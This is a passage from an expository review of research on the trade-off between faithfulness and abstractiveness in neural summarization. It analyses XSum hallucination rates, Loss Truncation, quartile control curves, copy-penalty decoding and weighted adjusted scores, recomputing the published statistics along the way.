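The human-written sentences in the table were rated less truthful than the Transformer's. Lebanoff, Dernoncourt and colleagues give two reasons. Some of the human-written sentences contained information missing from the source, and raters sometimes judged a sentence less truthful because it reused less of the source's wording. If raters do this regularly, part of the measured trade-off comes from errors in the ratings.

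Durmus and colleagues also found that workers agreed less about abstractive text. On average, between 76% and 95% of workers gave the majority answer for the CNN/DailyMail systems, but only 70% to 72% did for those trained on XSum. If five people each answered by tossing a coin, about 69% would give the majority answer on average, so the XSum ratings give little information about any particular sentence.

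Random answers pull a system's average toward 50%, so they could have exaggerated BERTSUM's drop from 95% to 61%, but they cannot explain how the pointer-generator reached 40%. Errors were also common when the rating was more careful. Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators through two pilot studies, and agreement on XSum summaries was between 0.67 and 0.73 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These annotators found hallucinations in 73% to 79% of each system's summaries. Their standard was stricter, since one unsupported word was enough, but their results make it unlikely that most of the errors reported on XSum came from confused raters.

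### Reference summaries contain unsupported content

Models trained on XSum may also hallucinate because their training examples contain unsupported content, which Maynez and colleagues found in 76.9% of the dataset's reference summaries. Much of this content arises because XSum removes each article's opening sentence from the source and uses it as the reference. Journalists often introduce people in that sentence. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, the source mentions only "Ms Wood", while the reference has "Plaid Cymru leader Leanne Wood". A model trained to predict such references learns to add names and job titles even when the source doesn't contain them.

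The errors of the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested partly match those of the references:

| Summaries containing | References | Four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic hallucinations (added information) | 73.1% | 63.3% to 71.5% |
| Intrinsic hallucinations (misused source material) | 7.4% | 16.9% to 19.9% |

The systems added information about as often as the references did, as expected if they were imitating them. But they misused source material more than twice as often as the references did, so imitation can't explain all of their errors. The pointer-generator had the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucinations (added information) and the highest rate of intrinsic ones (misused source material). Its copying mechanism helped it use words from the article but did not ensure that it combined them correctly. The system built on BERT had the lowest intrinsic rate and was the most faithful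 overall, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to pretraining.

If unsupported references are a major cause of errors, removing them should make summaries more faithful. Roit and colleagues tested this on XSum with the 11-billion-parameter T5. They used the entailment classifier to discard training examples whose reference the article did not support, then retrained the model on the remaining 60%. Three raters judged summaries of 100 test articles.

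| Version | Supported by the article | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.3% | 69% |
| Training on filtered references | 31.3% | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker penalty | 56.6% | 75% |
| Human reference | 23.6% | not reported |

Filtering raised the share of supported summaries by only 4 points, and the margins of error were about 5 points on each figure. This result is weak evidence against references as a cause, because the filter was too lenient. The raters found only 23.6% of the references supported, close to the 23.1% that Maynez and colleagues had found. If the training set had the same proportion and the filter kept every supported reference, those references would still make up at most 39% of the filtered set. The model therefore still learned mostly from references with unsupported content.

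Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect, doubling the share of supported summaries. The model had already learned from reference summaries, but this stage of training scored its summaries only against the article. The improvement suggests that much of the model's hallucination came from what its earlier training had rewarded. A model that never learned from such references might make fewer additions of this kind.

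The same training shortened the summaries from an average of 21.7 tokens (words or punctuation marks) to 17.7 and raised coverage by 6 points. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from the version with the stronger penalty, all cases in which the classifier's label had changed during training. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making fewer claims and using more of the article's own words. Estimating how much came from copying would require comparing the model with an ordinary summarizer that also had 75% coverage.

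## Comparing a system with controls that copy equally much

To judge how much of a gain in faithfulness comes from copying, Ladhak and colleagues trained several control models, summarizers that copy by different amounts and get no treatment intended to improve faithfulness. A system's effective faithfulness is its faithfulness minus that of a control with the same coverage.

Ladhak and colleagues used human judgments for this comparison because scores on the automatic metrics also rose with copying. On Gigaword, models whose summaries had a higher average density scored higher on entailment, FactCC and DAE.

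### Building the curve

The procedure has six steps:

1. Calculate the coverage of every reference summary in the training data.
2. Divide the training examples into four groups at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of coverage. Q1 has the most abstractive references and Q4 the most extractive.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of BART on each group in the usual way. Another copy, the baseline, learns from all the data.
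4. Have all five models summarize the same 200 randomly chosen articles.
5. Ask three crowd workers whether the article supports each summary, and average the percentage who agree.
6. Plot the faithfulness of the four controls against the coverage of their summaries, and join the points.

The workers were to accept a summary only if a reader could infer all its information from the article, and to ignore small grammatical errors.

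The controls often differ in wording more than in meaning. For a WikiHow article on outsourcing, Q1 generated "Conduct an initial search for qualified contractors and freelancers", while Q4 generated "Look for contractors and freelancers to bid on the work". Every word of the Q4 summary occurs in the article.

### Reading the Gigaword curve

To find the control score for a system whose coverage x falls between two controls, with coverages c₁ and c₂ and faithfulness f₁ and f₂, one can interpolate along the line that joins them:

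control(x) = f₁ + (x − c₁) ÷ (c₂ − c₁) × (f₂ − f₁)

effective faithfulness = faithfulness − control(x)

The baseline has a coverage of 76.12%, between Q3 (73.64%) and Q4 (86.94%). The control score at that coverage is 86.67 + (2.48 ÷ 13.30) × 2.50, or 87.14%. The baseline scored 83.33%, so its effective faithfulness is −3.8 points. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Gigaword model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at that coverage | Effective faithfulness |
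|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 50.25% | 71.83% | | |
| Q2 | 60.57% | 79.50% | | |
| Q3 | 73.64% | 86.67% | | |
| Baseline | 76.12% | 83.33% | 87.14% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.55% | 87.17% | 87.78% | −0.6 |
| Q4 | 86.94% | 89.17% | | |

A system that used Q4's summary for a random 19% of articles and Q3's for the rest would have the same expected coverage as the baseline, and its expected faithfulness would be 87.14%, the value on the straight line. The baseline is therefore less faithful than a random mix of two controls, each trained on a quarter of the baseline's data.

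The curve also flattens as coverage rises. Each extra point of coverage comes with 0.74 more points of faithfulness between Q1 and Q2, 0.55 between Q2 and Q3, and only 0.19 between Q3 and Q4. If the true relationship bends smoothly, it lies slightly above the straight segments, so the shortfalls in the table are slightly too small.

### Loss Truncation and DAE-based training

Loss Truncation is a training method that ignores the examples that are hardest for a model to predict. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) point out that a few very unlikely references can have a large effect on a model in ordinary training, because the loss for a reference is the negative logarithm of its probability, which has no upper limit. They checked 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% required facts missing from the source. For example, one source sentence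 reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new system for personal computers, and its headline adds that the upgrade becomes available on Thursday. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the others.

The method first trains the model normally on all the data, because early losses are uninformative and the model can learn to write fluently even from flawed headlines. It then keeps a running estimate of the loss that a fraction c of examples exceed, and stops learning from any example above that threshold.

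Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6 for Gigaword. If 35% of headlines contain new facts and the method drops 60%, the source supports at least 25 of every 60 dropped headlines. Many of these are probably good paraphrases, since a reworded headline is harder to predict than a copied one. Kang and Hashimoto write that the method biases the model toward easily predicted titles, so it probably also increases copying.

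They also give a theoretical justification. The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, when nobody could tell the model's output from human references, to 1. With KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ordinary training minimizes, their bound is:

TV² ≤ ½ KL(remaining references ‖ model) + 2c + c²

Ignoring bad references can make the KL term much smaller, but it adds 2c + c² to the bound. At c = 0.6, the setting used on Gigaword, this adds 1.56. Since TV² can never exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing at that setting, and the support for the method on Gigaword comes from its results.

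In the original test, crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. Loss Truncation averaged 3.79, against 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search (a standard way of finding a probable output) and 3.63 for the human headlines. The version that scored 3.79 also sampled many headlines and chose one at random from the most probable tenth, so the gain does not come from the training method alone. The comparison did not adjust for how much each system copied from the article.

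The other treatment, from Goyal and Durrett (2021), works on individual words. A detector built on DAE marks the words of each reference that the source does not support, and training skips them:

loss = −Σ mₜ log P(word t)

Here mₜ is 1 for a supported word and 0 for an unsupported one. In the Microsoft headline, the model could still learn from "Microsoft" while ignoring "Thursday", whereas Loss Truncation keeps or drops the whole headline. On Gigaword, DAE-based training fell about 1.2 points below the curve.

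### How much of the gain comes from copying

Loss Truncation raised faithfulness on Gigaword by 3.8 points over the baseline but scored 0.6 points below the curve. Ladhak and colleagues' numbers do not quite support their conclusion that most of this improvement comes from more extractive output.

Loss Truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points, from 76.12% to 79.55%. At the slope of this part of the curve, that increase would raise faithfulness by about 0.6 points. The other 3.2 points of the faithfulness gain come from Loss Truncation being closer to the curve than the baseline, which is well below it. Copying would explain most of the gain only if faithfulness rose much faster with coverage for the baseline than for the controls. That is possible, since the baseline isn't on the curve, but the study doesn't test it.

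Loss Truncation did no better than fine-tuning BART on references with higher coverage, a simple alternative that copies equally much. It would have to score above the curve to show that it paraphrases more accurately than ordinary training allows. It did improve on the usual baseline in this sample, even after allowing for the extra copying. The same four numbers support both conclusions because the baseline is far below the controls.

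### The WikiHow results

The preprint's table of quartile results appears to have its two WikiHow columns swapped. It lists the baseline with a coverage of 88.28% and a faithfulness of 82.52%, but a later table in the same paper reverses the two values. Coverage (82.76%) is also lower than faithfulness (86.94%) in the final comparison. In addition, the printed order would put Loss Truncation more than 12 points above the WikiHow curve, although Ladhak and colleagues report that it fails to beat the controls. The table below therefore switches the two columns.

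| WikiHow model | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 67.82% | 81.34% |
| Q2 | 76.21% | 85.34% |
| Q3 | 80.35% | 87.59% |
| Q4 | 91.08% | 90.19% |
| Baseline | 82.52% | 88.28% |

The baseline is 0.2 points above the curve with these values, but 1.2 points below it with the slightly different values from the final comparison. Loss Truncation, at 84.93% coverage and 87.84% faithfulness, is 0.9 points below the curve. Ladhak and colleagues report that DAE-based training was above the curve on WikiHow, but below it on Gigaword.

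With 200 summaries and three votes each, every faithfulness score should be a multiple of 1/600, so as a percentage it should end in .00, .17, .33, .50, .67 or .83. The Gigaword scores of the controls, the baseline and Loss Truncation fit this pattern. None of the WikiHow scores in the table does, whichever column holds the faithfulness values, so WikiHow probably had a different number of articles or votes.

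In the preprint's abstract, Ladhak and colleagues state that the baseline and Loss Truncation are both worse than the control. In the published abstract, they write more cautiously that the baseline and the recent methods "fail to consistently improve" over the control, a claim that fits the results on the two datasets better.

### Why the baseline falls below its own controls

The baseline uses the same model and training method as the controls and sees about four times as much data, so one would expect it to lie on or above the curve.

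Part of the shortfall could come from averaging. The baseline learned from references of every kind, so it may copy heavily for some articles and reword freely for others. When the curve flattens as coverage rises, such a mixture is less faithful than a system that always copies a moderate amount, because the abstractive summaries lose more faithfulness than the extractive ones gain. An equal mix of summaries from the four Gigaword controls would have 67.9% coverage and 81.8% faithfulness, 1.7 points below the curve. The least faithful mix with the baseline's coverage, 29% from Q1 and 71% from Q4, would score 84.1%, 3.1 points below the curve. The baseline scored even lower, so averaging can explain some of its shortfall but probably not all. On WikiHow, the curve is straighter and an equal mix falls only 0.7 points below it, which is consistent with the baseline's smaller shortfall there.

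Dividing the data by coverage may also separate references that the source supports from those it doesn't. A name or date missing from the source lowers a reference's coverage, so unsupported references should collect in the abstractive groups. In the Microsoft headline, only one of the nine words, "Microsoft", appears in the source, so the example would almost certainly fall in Q1. If this pattern is common, the Q3 and Q4 models were trained on cleaner data than the baseline and are not really untreated. They would have received a simple form of the filtering that Loss Truncation and DAE-based training are also meant to provide. That would explain why both methods moved toward the Gigaword curve without rising above it.

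Ladhak and colleagues describe the groups only by size and length, so the explanation remains a guess. Checking a few hundred references from each group for unsupported content would test it directly. If Q1 proved much noisier than Q4, some of the increase in faithfulness along the curve would come from better training data rather than from more copying.

The shortfall could also be partly chance.

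### How small a difference the method can detect

A score of 87% from 200 summaries has a standard error of 1.4 points if the three workers vote independently on each summary, and 2.4 points if they always agree. The true standard error should lie between the two.

Effective faithfulness is less certain than a single score because the controls' scores also have errors. If the models' errors are independent, the baseline's Gigaword shortfall of 3.8 points has a standard error of 1.9 to 3.3 points. All the models summarized the same articles, which probably makes the comparison more precise, but the published averages do not show by how much. The baseline's shortfall is therefore suggestive, while the differences of 0.6 points for Loss Truncation and 1.2 points for DAE-based training could easily be zero or have the opposite sign. Loss Truncation's raw gain over the baseline is about as uncertain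 as the baseline's shortfall.

Under the same assumption of independence, a standard error of half a point would require roughly 3,000 to 9,000 articles. Each point on the curve also comes from a single fine-tuned model. Training again with the examples in a different random order would produce somewhat different summaries, and the calculation does not include this variation.

### Other differences between the controls

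The method assumes that the controls differ only in how much they copy. On Gigaword, length is no problem, since the average source has 31 or 32 words in every group and the average reference has about 8. The WikiHow groups are less alike:

| WikiHow group | Training examples | Average source | Average reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 328,470 | 51 words | 7.6 words |
| Q2 | 221,452 | 76 words | 7.4 words |
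| Q3 | 206,558 | 85 words | 6.0 words |
| Q4 | 243,837 | 92 words | 5.5 words |

Longer sources tend to raise coverage, and shorter summaries make fewer claims that could be wrong. Suppose every word had the same chance of introducing an error, and each control's summaries were as long as its training references. Shortening Q1's summaries from 7.6 to 5.5 words would then raise its faithfulness from 81% to about 86%, which is more than half of the difference between Q1 and Q4. By this rough calculation, brevity could account for much of the WikiHow curve.

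The groups are unequal in size because many references have the same coverage, and all the examples tied at a boundary go into the same group. Each control is trained on far fewer examples than the baseline. If more data would make the controls better, the curve is too low, and systems trained on the full dataset have an unfair advantage over it. This effect is probably small on Gigaword, where even the smallest group has about 900,000 examples.

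Coverage is also only one way to match systems. For a WikiHow article on describing the participants in a study, the baseline wrote "Describe who is involved in the study" and Loss Truncation wrote "Describe people who take part in your study". Their coverage is almost equal, at 86% and 88%. But Loss Truncation copied seven words in a row, which gives its summary a density of 6.1, compared with 1.4 for the baseline's. A control with the same coverage as a system may therefore copy in much shorter pieces. Plotting faithfulness against density instead of coverage could change how systems compare with the controls.

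The controls also need to use the same underlying model as the system under test. A stronger model can copy less and still be more faithful, as was the case with BERTSUM. A new method built on a strong model could therefore appear above the curve only because the controls were built on a weaker one.

Finally, the references in the training data must vary in how much they copy. Ladhak and colleagues note that the method is less likely to work otherwise, because all four controls would behave alike. They add that datasets with more varied references generally have more faithfulness problems, so the method is available where researchers most need it. Even with varied references, the curve covers a limited range. On Gigaword it runs from 50% to 87% coverage, and there is no control score for a system outside that range.

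### Later uses of the idea

Three members of the original team later measured Loss Truncation again. In *Improving Faithfulness by Augmenting Negative Summaries from Fake Documents*, Wang, Ladhak and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BART on three datasets and had three workers judge 100 summaries from each system. They counted a summary as faithful if at least two workers accepted it, and also reported each system's favorable votes out of 300. They did not train quartile controls, but they reported coverage and density beside the human judgments.

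| Dataset | Training | Faithful by majority | Favorable votes | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | Ordinary | 70% | 206 | 73% | 1.9 |
| Gigaword | Loss Truncation | 76% | 204 | 80% | 2.7 |
| WikiHow | Ordinary | 87% | 233 | 81% | 1.8 |
| WikiHow | Loss Truncation | 83% | 228 | 83% | 2.0 |
| XSum | Ordinary | 64% | 192 | 76% | 1.7 |
| XSum | Loss Truncation | 61% | 188 | 76% | 1.7 |

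On Gigaword, Loss Truncation gained six points by majority vote but received two fewer votes in total. The control curve uses the share of votes, and on that measure the method gained nothing, despite copying noticeably more. On the other two datasets it scored lower on both measures. With only 100 summaries each, none of these differences is conclusive, but they make the 3.2-point improvement in effective faithfulness from the first study seem less certain.

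The second study also shows why researchers cannot use a curve from one experiment to judge systems in another. Its Gigaword baseline received 69% of the possible votes at 73% coverage. The curve from the first study gives about 86% at that coverage, although both studies fine-tuned the same size of BART. The difference of almost 18 points probably comes mostly from different raters, instructions or articles. For a fair comparison, the same raters need to judge the controls and the new systems together.

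Reporting coverage alongside faithfulness is enough when two systems copy almost the same amount. It is less useful when they don't, as with the two Gigaword models, because a reader cannot tell how much more faithfulness to expect from seven extra points of coverage.

*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) uses the same plot, but the points are different ways of generating summaries from a trained model, and the horizontal axis is MINT instead of coverage. Human raters judged 200 XSum examples. One method adds lookahead to beam search, so it evaluates possible continuations of a partial summary before choosing the next word. Relative to ordinary beam search, this raised faithfulness by 29.9% and lowered MINT by 7.3%. The paper reports that the gain is four times the loss.

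That ratio of four is hard to interpret without controls. It is much higher than the ratio between Q1 and Q2 on Gigaword, which is about one half (faithfulness rose by 10.7% while the share of uncopied words fell by 20.7%), and the ratio is lower still between the more extractive controls. The starting scores on XSum may explain part of the difference. XSum summaries usually start with a very high MINT, so losing a few points is a small percentage drop, while adding the same number of points to a low faithfulness score is a large percentage gain. Controls trained on XSum could show how much of the gain in faithfulness would come from extra copying alone.

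*Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) applies a similar plot to dialogue, where a system has to answer from a background passage. It measures copying by the longest common subsequence, as a share of the response, and faithfulness by an automatic score called Critic. Models with better Critic scores tended to copy more, though not always. Since the plot has no human judgments, part of the trend could come from a bias in Critic toward copied text, which the metrics used on Gigaword may also have had.

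*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) studies text that language models generate with citations. It criticizes earlier work for treating abstraction as a continuous quantity, as the horizontal axis of a control curve does, and instead uses distinct levels that correspond to differences users would recognize. It also examines how hard the output is for users to verify, which a control curve doesn't measure.

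None of these papers includes a newly trained set of quartile controls. Training takes little compute, since each BART model took Ladhak and colleagues about three hours on one graphics processor. Human rating takes more work, because four controls require 2,400 judgments per dataset.

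## Varying abstractiveness within one model, and scores adjusted for it

Quartile controls require training four new models for every dataset, each on different references. Dreyer and colleagues draw their curve with a single trained model, changing only how heavily the program penalizes copied text when it searches for a summary.

### Penalizing long copied runs

The method multiplies the probability of a summary by a discount for every fragment copied from the source. For a fragment of f words, the discount is:

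discount = 2^(−f² ÷ h²)

The developer chooses h, the length of a copied fragment that halves the summary's probability. A smaller h gives a stronger penalty. With h = 2, a copied run of four words divides the probability by 16, two separate runs of two words divide it by 4, and four separate single words divide it by only 2. A ten-word run divides it by more than 33 million with h = 2, but by 76 with h = 4.

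Dreyer and colleagues square the length of a copied run because they consider ten words copied in a row more extractive than the same ten words used separately. The inverse of the discount rewards copying, so with h = 2, a four-word run multiplies the probability by 16.

The method penalizes density directly, because multiplying the discounts for all the fragments adds their exponents, and the sum of the squared fragment lengths equals density times the number of words in the summary. Dreyer and colleagues nevertheless report the results in MINT.

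In the supreme court example, at h = 4, the formula divides the probability of an exact copy of the 15-word source by about 17,000. It divides the probability of the version with "decision" and "that" by only 13. The formula does not depend on meaning, so an invented word would break up the copied run just as effectively as either synonym.

### Applying the penalty word by word

The program applies the penalty in steps, as BART generates each word. Beam search keeps a small number of partial summaries, extends each with possible next words, and retains the most probable results. If a word would extend a copied fragment to l words, the program multiplies its probability by the discount for l words and divides out the discount it had already applied for l − 1 words. The net effect of the new word is:

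factor = 2^(−(2l − 1) ÷ h²)

With h = 2, the factors for the first four words of a fragment are 0.84, 0.59, 0.42 and 0.30, which multiply to 1/16. Each further copied word brings a larger penalty than the one before.

Suppose the model has written "the supreme court reserved its" and gives "verdict" a probability of 60% and "decision" 30%. "Verdict" would be the sixth copied word in a row. At h = 4, its factor is 0.62, which reduces it to 37%, still above "decision". At h = 2, its factor is 0.15, which reduces it to 9%, below "decision". Choosing "decision" ends the copied run, so the next copied word starts a new fragment and has a factor of 0.84 again.

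Earlier penalties on copying were designed for pointer-generator networks, but this one needs only a model's word probabilities. The released code can work with any beam decoder, according to the project documentation on Ecosyste.ms, but it requires changes to the decoder.

### Results from 17 settings

The main experiment in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality* (2021) uses four BART models. One was trained on CNN/DailyMail, one on XSum, and two on Multi-News, with the combined source articles cut to 800 words for one and 500 for the other. Each model summarized 600 test inputs at four settings, except the XSum model, which used five, for a total of 17 combinations of model and setting and 10,200 summaries.

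Three workers judged one sentence from each summary, with longer sentences more likely to be chosen. A statistical model that estimates each worker's reliability combined the three answers into a single yes or no. One set of 600 summaries was judged twice, several weeks apart, and the faithfulness rates were 91.2% and 92.0%.

Each cell of the table gives the share of faithful sentences, followed by the MINT score.

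| Model | Copying rewarded (h = 2) | Default | Copying penalized (h = 4) | Copying penalized (h = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 94.8% at 9.7 | 91.2% at 17.6 | 87.0% at 43.5 | 76.7% at 70.8 |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 82.2% at 26.8 | 73.5% at 37.0 | 68.5% at 56.1 | 53.5% at 76.2 |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 73.5% at 33.6 | 66.5% at 45.9 | 59.7% at 62.3 | 46.5% at 79.7 |
| XSum | 51.7% at 74.5 | 45.3% at 80.8 | 43.7% at 84.0 | 40.7% at 88.3 |

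The fifth XSum setting has a stronger reward for copying (h = 1), which gave 53.7% at a MINT of 55.8.

In all four models, faithfulness fell at every step toward more abstractive output. With 600 judgments per setting, each rate has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so the overall declines are far too large to be due to chance.

The rates are for single sentences, and whole summaries would contain errors more often. If a summary had three sentences with independent errors, 76% of summaries would be free of errors at a rate of 91.2% per sentence, and 45% at a rate of 76.7%.

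The XSum rates are also higher than a strict comparison with the model's input would give. Dreyer and colleagues restored each article's missing opening sentence before asking workers to judge the summaries, so a name or date that the model never saw but guessed correctly could count as supported.

### How fast faithfulness falls

Dreyer and colleagues fit a straight line to each model's points and read off the faithfulness at a MINT of 50%, which they call F@50. The slopes in the next table, calculated from their published rates, are the points of faithfulness each model loses per point of MINT.

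| Model | Loss from default to strongest penalty | Loss on a line through all settings | F@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.27 | 0.28 | 84.4% |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 0.51 | 0.54 | 68.9% |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 0.59 | 0.57 | 64.4% |
| XSum | 0.61 | 0.39 | 56.7% |

Increasing abstractiveness reduces faithfulness about twice as much in the Multi-News models as in the CNN/DailyMail model. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on the model and its training data as well as on the amount of copying.

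The XSum figure is an extrapolation, because no XSum setting had a MINT below 55.8. It also depends heavily on that one setting. A line through the other four would have a slope of 0.79 and reach about 71% at a MINT of 50. The strong reward also seems to have damaged the summaries in other ways, since their ROUGE-L (a version of ROUGE based on the longest common subsequence) fell from 36.8 to 30.8. The other settings changed ROUGE-L by less than 4 points in every model.

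The difference between the datasets is clear even without a fitted line. With the strongest reward for copying, the XSum model was less abstractive than the CNN/DailyMail model with the strongest penalty (a MINT of 55.8 against 70.8), yet it was 23 points less faithful. The amount of copying cannot explain that gap, but the datasets also differ in other ways, including summary length and the kind of references.

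Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) rated only 150 summaries per setting in an earlier version of the paper, *Analyzing the Abstractiveness-Factuality Tradeoff With Nonlinear Abstractiveness Constraints*. In that version, F@50 was 81.3% for CNN/DailyMail and 52.6% for XSum. Both figures were 3 or 4 points higher in the larger experiment, and the gap between them stayed at about 28 points.

### Training on references to missing text

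The researchers used two Multi-News models to test what happens when reference summaries contain details missing from the model's input. They shortened the source articles, with a limit of 800 words for one model and 500 for the other, but left the references unchanged. With the 500-word limit, more of each reference describes text that was cut, and the model learns to add details that are not in its input.

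At the default settings, the 500-word model was 7 points less faithful than the 800-word model (66.5% against 73.5%), but also 8.9 MINT points more abstractive. At the 800-word model's slope, the extra abstractiveness would account for 4.8 of the 7 points, leaving 2.2. The two models' F@50 scores differ by 4.5 points. These scores are probably more reliable here because they use 2,400 judgments per model instead of 600.

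The true effect could be slightly larger. A shorter source raises MINT for the same wording, so some of the 500-word model's summaries may be less abstractive than their scores suggest. If so, those summaries should be more faithful.

The comparison cannot completely isolate the effect of the training data, because the 500-word model also received less text when it summarized the test articles. The earlier experiment did not show the effect. Both models had an F@50 of 70.5%, and Dreyer and colleagues described their trend lines as almost identical. That experiment had a quarter as many ratings and started from a version of BART already trained on CNN/DailyMail, whereas the later one started from the general model. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

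### One score for both quantities

F@50 requires several settings per model. To score a single set of summaries, Dreyer and colleagues average faithfulness F and abstractiveness A, measured by MINT, and give faithfulness twice the weight:

adjusted score = (2F + A) ÷ 3

A system that loses one point of faithfulness can make up for it with two points of MINT.

Dreyer and colleagues compare faithfulness and abstractiveness to precision and recall in a search engine. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that are retrieved. An engine can easily achieve high precision by returning only a few safe results, just as a summarizer can achieve high faithfulness by copying. Researchers therefore report precision together with recall, often as a harmonic mean called the F-score. Dreyer and colleagues instead use an ordinary weighted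 average, because a harmonic mean would approach zero for a faithful summary that copies everything.

The analogy supports reporting both quantities more strongly than it supports averaging them. A search engine with low recall misses documents its user needs, but a summary with low abstractiveness may still serve its reader well. Dreyer and colleagues themselves call abstractiveness "a desirable stylistic property".

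They defend the double weight by arguing that a summary must above all represent its source accurately, and that inaccurate text can harm society. They acknowledge that no weight is correct in advance, and say they follow a common practice of counting the more important measure twice. The four papers they cite for this practice deal with word structure, spelling correction, evaluation of text generated from meaning graphs, and detection of grooming in online chats. None bears on how much faithfulness a reader would give up for original wording.

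A few cases show what the weight implies. The first and last rows are hypothetical.

| System | Faithful | MINT | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a source sentence | 100% | 0% | 66.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, default | 91.2% | 17.6% | 66.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, strongest penalty | 76.7% | 70.8% | 74.7 |
| Multi-News (800 words), h = 4 penalty | 68.5% | 56.1% | 64.4 |
| Half unfaithful, no overlap with the source | 50% | 100% | 66.7 |

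The most abstractive CNN/DailyMail setting scores highest by 8 points, even though it is 14.5 points less faithful than the default. A system that is wrong half the time but never reuses the source's wording scores the same as the default and a plain copy of the source. The Multi-News row shows the best result from either Multi-News model, but returning the first sentence of every article would score higher.

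When the trade-off is close to a straight line, the adjusted score is highest at one of the extremes. More abstraction raises the score if faithfulness falls by less than half a point per point of MINT, and more copying raises it if faithfulness falls faster. The CNN/DailyMail model loses only 0.28 points of faithfulness per point of MINT, so its most abstractive setting scores best. At that setting, its summaries copy less than the human references, whose MINT is 59.6%. Katwe and colleagues treat abstractiveness well beyond that of the reference as a warning sign, but the adjusted score does not penalize it.

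A different weight would also change which setting scores highest. On CNN/DailyMail, the strongest penalty on copying scores highest until faithfulness counts about 2.7 times as much as MINT. The milder penalty scores highest between about 2.7 and 4.3 times, and the setting that rewards copying does above that. Any of the three settings can therefore come out best even when faithfulness counts more than MINT.

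### Comparing five models

Dreyer and colleagues also rated 600 CNN/DailyMail summaries from each of five models. Four of the models appeared in the 2020 ratings by Durmus and colleagues, and the fifth is BART. FastRL appears in the paper as AbsRL. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, is the difference between each model's faithfulness and the value of BART's trend line at the same MINT.

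| Model | MINT | Faithful | Adjusted score | Distance from BART's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 5.5% | 92.5% | 63.5 | −3.3 |
| BART | 16.8% | 91.2% | 66.4 | −1.4 |
| BERTSUM | 14.1% | 90.0% | 64.7 | −3.4 |
| FastRL | 18.9% | 81.5% | 60.6 | −10.5 |
| BottomUp | 17.2% | 67.3% | 50.6 | −25.2 |

The pointer-generator copies the most and has the highest faithfulness, but ranks third on the adjusted score, behind BART and BERTSUM. Its 1.3-point lead over BART in faithfulness is within the margin of error, and BART also does better on distance from the line. The pointer-generator's distance is extrapolated, since BART's lowest MINT score was 9.7. The order of the bottom two does not change, because the models' MINT scores are so similar that they can shift the adjusted score by at most 4.5 points.

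BottomUp has almost the same MINT score as BART but is 24 points less faithful, so the comparison needs no adjustment to show that BottomUp makes more errors. On XSum, BART was 8.5 points more faithful than BERTSUM (45.3% against 36.8%), with a MINT score only 2.6 points lower. At the slopes calculated for XSum, the difference in copying would explain about 1 or 2 of the 8.5 points.

The adjusted score can also use an automatic metric in place of human ratings, but it is then only as good as the metric. With FactCC, FastRL has the highest adjusted score of the five models, 64.1, and BART is fourth with 56.2. With human ratings, BART is first and FastRL is fourth. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that FastRL makes errors that FactCC and the question-answering metrics cannot detect well.

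Some metrics looked more reliable in the earlier experiment. Average scores from the question-answering metric QAGS correlated with the human rates at 0.96 across the 17 settings, but the correlation for individual summaries was only 0.41. Averages across settings are an easy test because copying and faithfulness rise and fall together, so a metric could do well simply by responding to copying. MINT alone has a correlation of −0.91 with the human rates, calculated from the same published averages. FEQA does no better, at 0.91, and FactCC does worse, at 0.69.

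### What readers preferred

An adjusted score assumes that readers value new wording. Dreyer and colleagues checked this by showing workers two summaries of the same input, one with the default setting and one with the h = 4 penalty. Workers chose which was more informative and which was more coherent, meaning easier to follow.

| Dataset and question | Preferred default | Preferred penalty | Equal |
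|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, informative | 36.5% | 46.5% | 17.0% |
| CNN/DailyMail, coherent | 36.7% | 39.2% | 24.2% |
| Multi-News (800 words), informative | 39.8% | 34.7% | 25.5% |
| Multi-News (800 words), coherent | 35.8% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| XSum, informative | 18.8% | 16.5% | 64.7% |
| XSum, coherent | 18.7% | 16.3% | 65.0% |

Dreyer and colleagues conclude that workers preferred the more abstractive version for CNN/DailyMail and the default for XSum, with mixed results for Multi-News. Most of these differences are small. The percentages are consistent with 600 comparisons per dataset, and at that sample size only the 10-point preference for informativeness on CNN/DailyMail is clearly larger than chance would produce. The XSum summaries were already highly abstractive, and the penalty raised their MINT by only about 3 points, so it is unsurprising that workers usually saw no difference.

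The CNN/DailyMail result suggests that moderate rewording can help when a model copies heavily. The h = 4 penalty raised MINT by 26 points and reduced faithfulness by 4.2. But the workers answered questions about informativeness and coherence, so their answers do not show whether readers would accept the additional errors, which the workers may not have noticed.

### Choosing between the three kinds of score

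The same change can look better or worse depending on whether it is judged by the distance from a control curve, the reading at a fixed MINT or the weighted average. The table compares two changes from these experiments. The first applies the strongest penalty to the CNN/DailyMail model. The second replaces the 500-word Multi-News model with the 800-word one, both at their default settings. Each distance is from the line of the model before the change.

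| Change | Adjusted score | F@50 | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail: strongest penalty | +8.0 | 0 | +0.3 |
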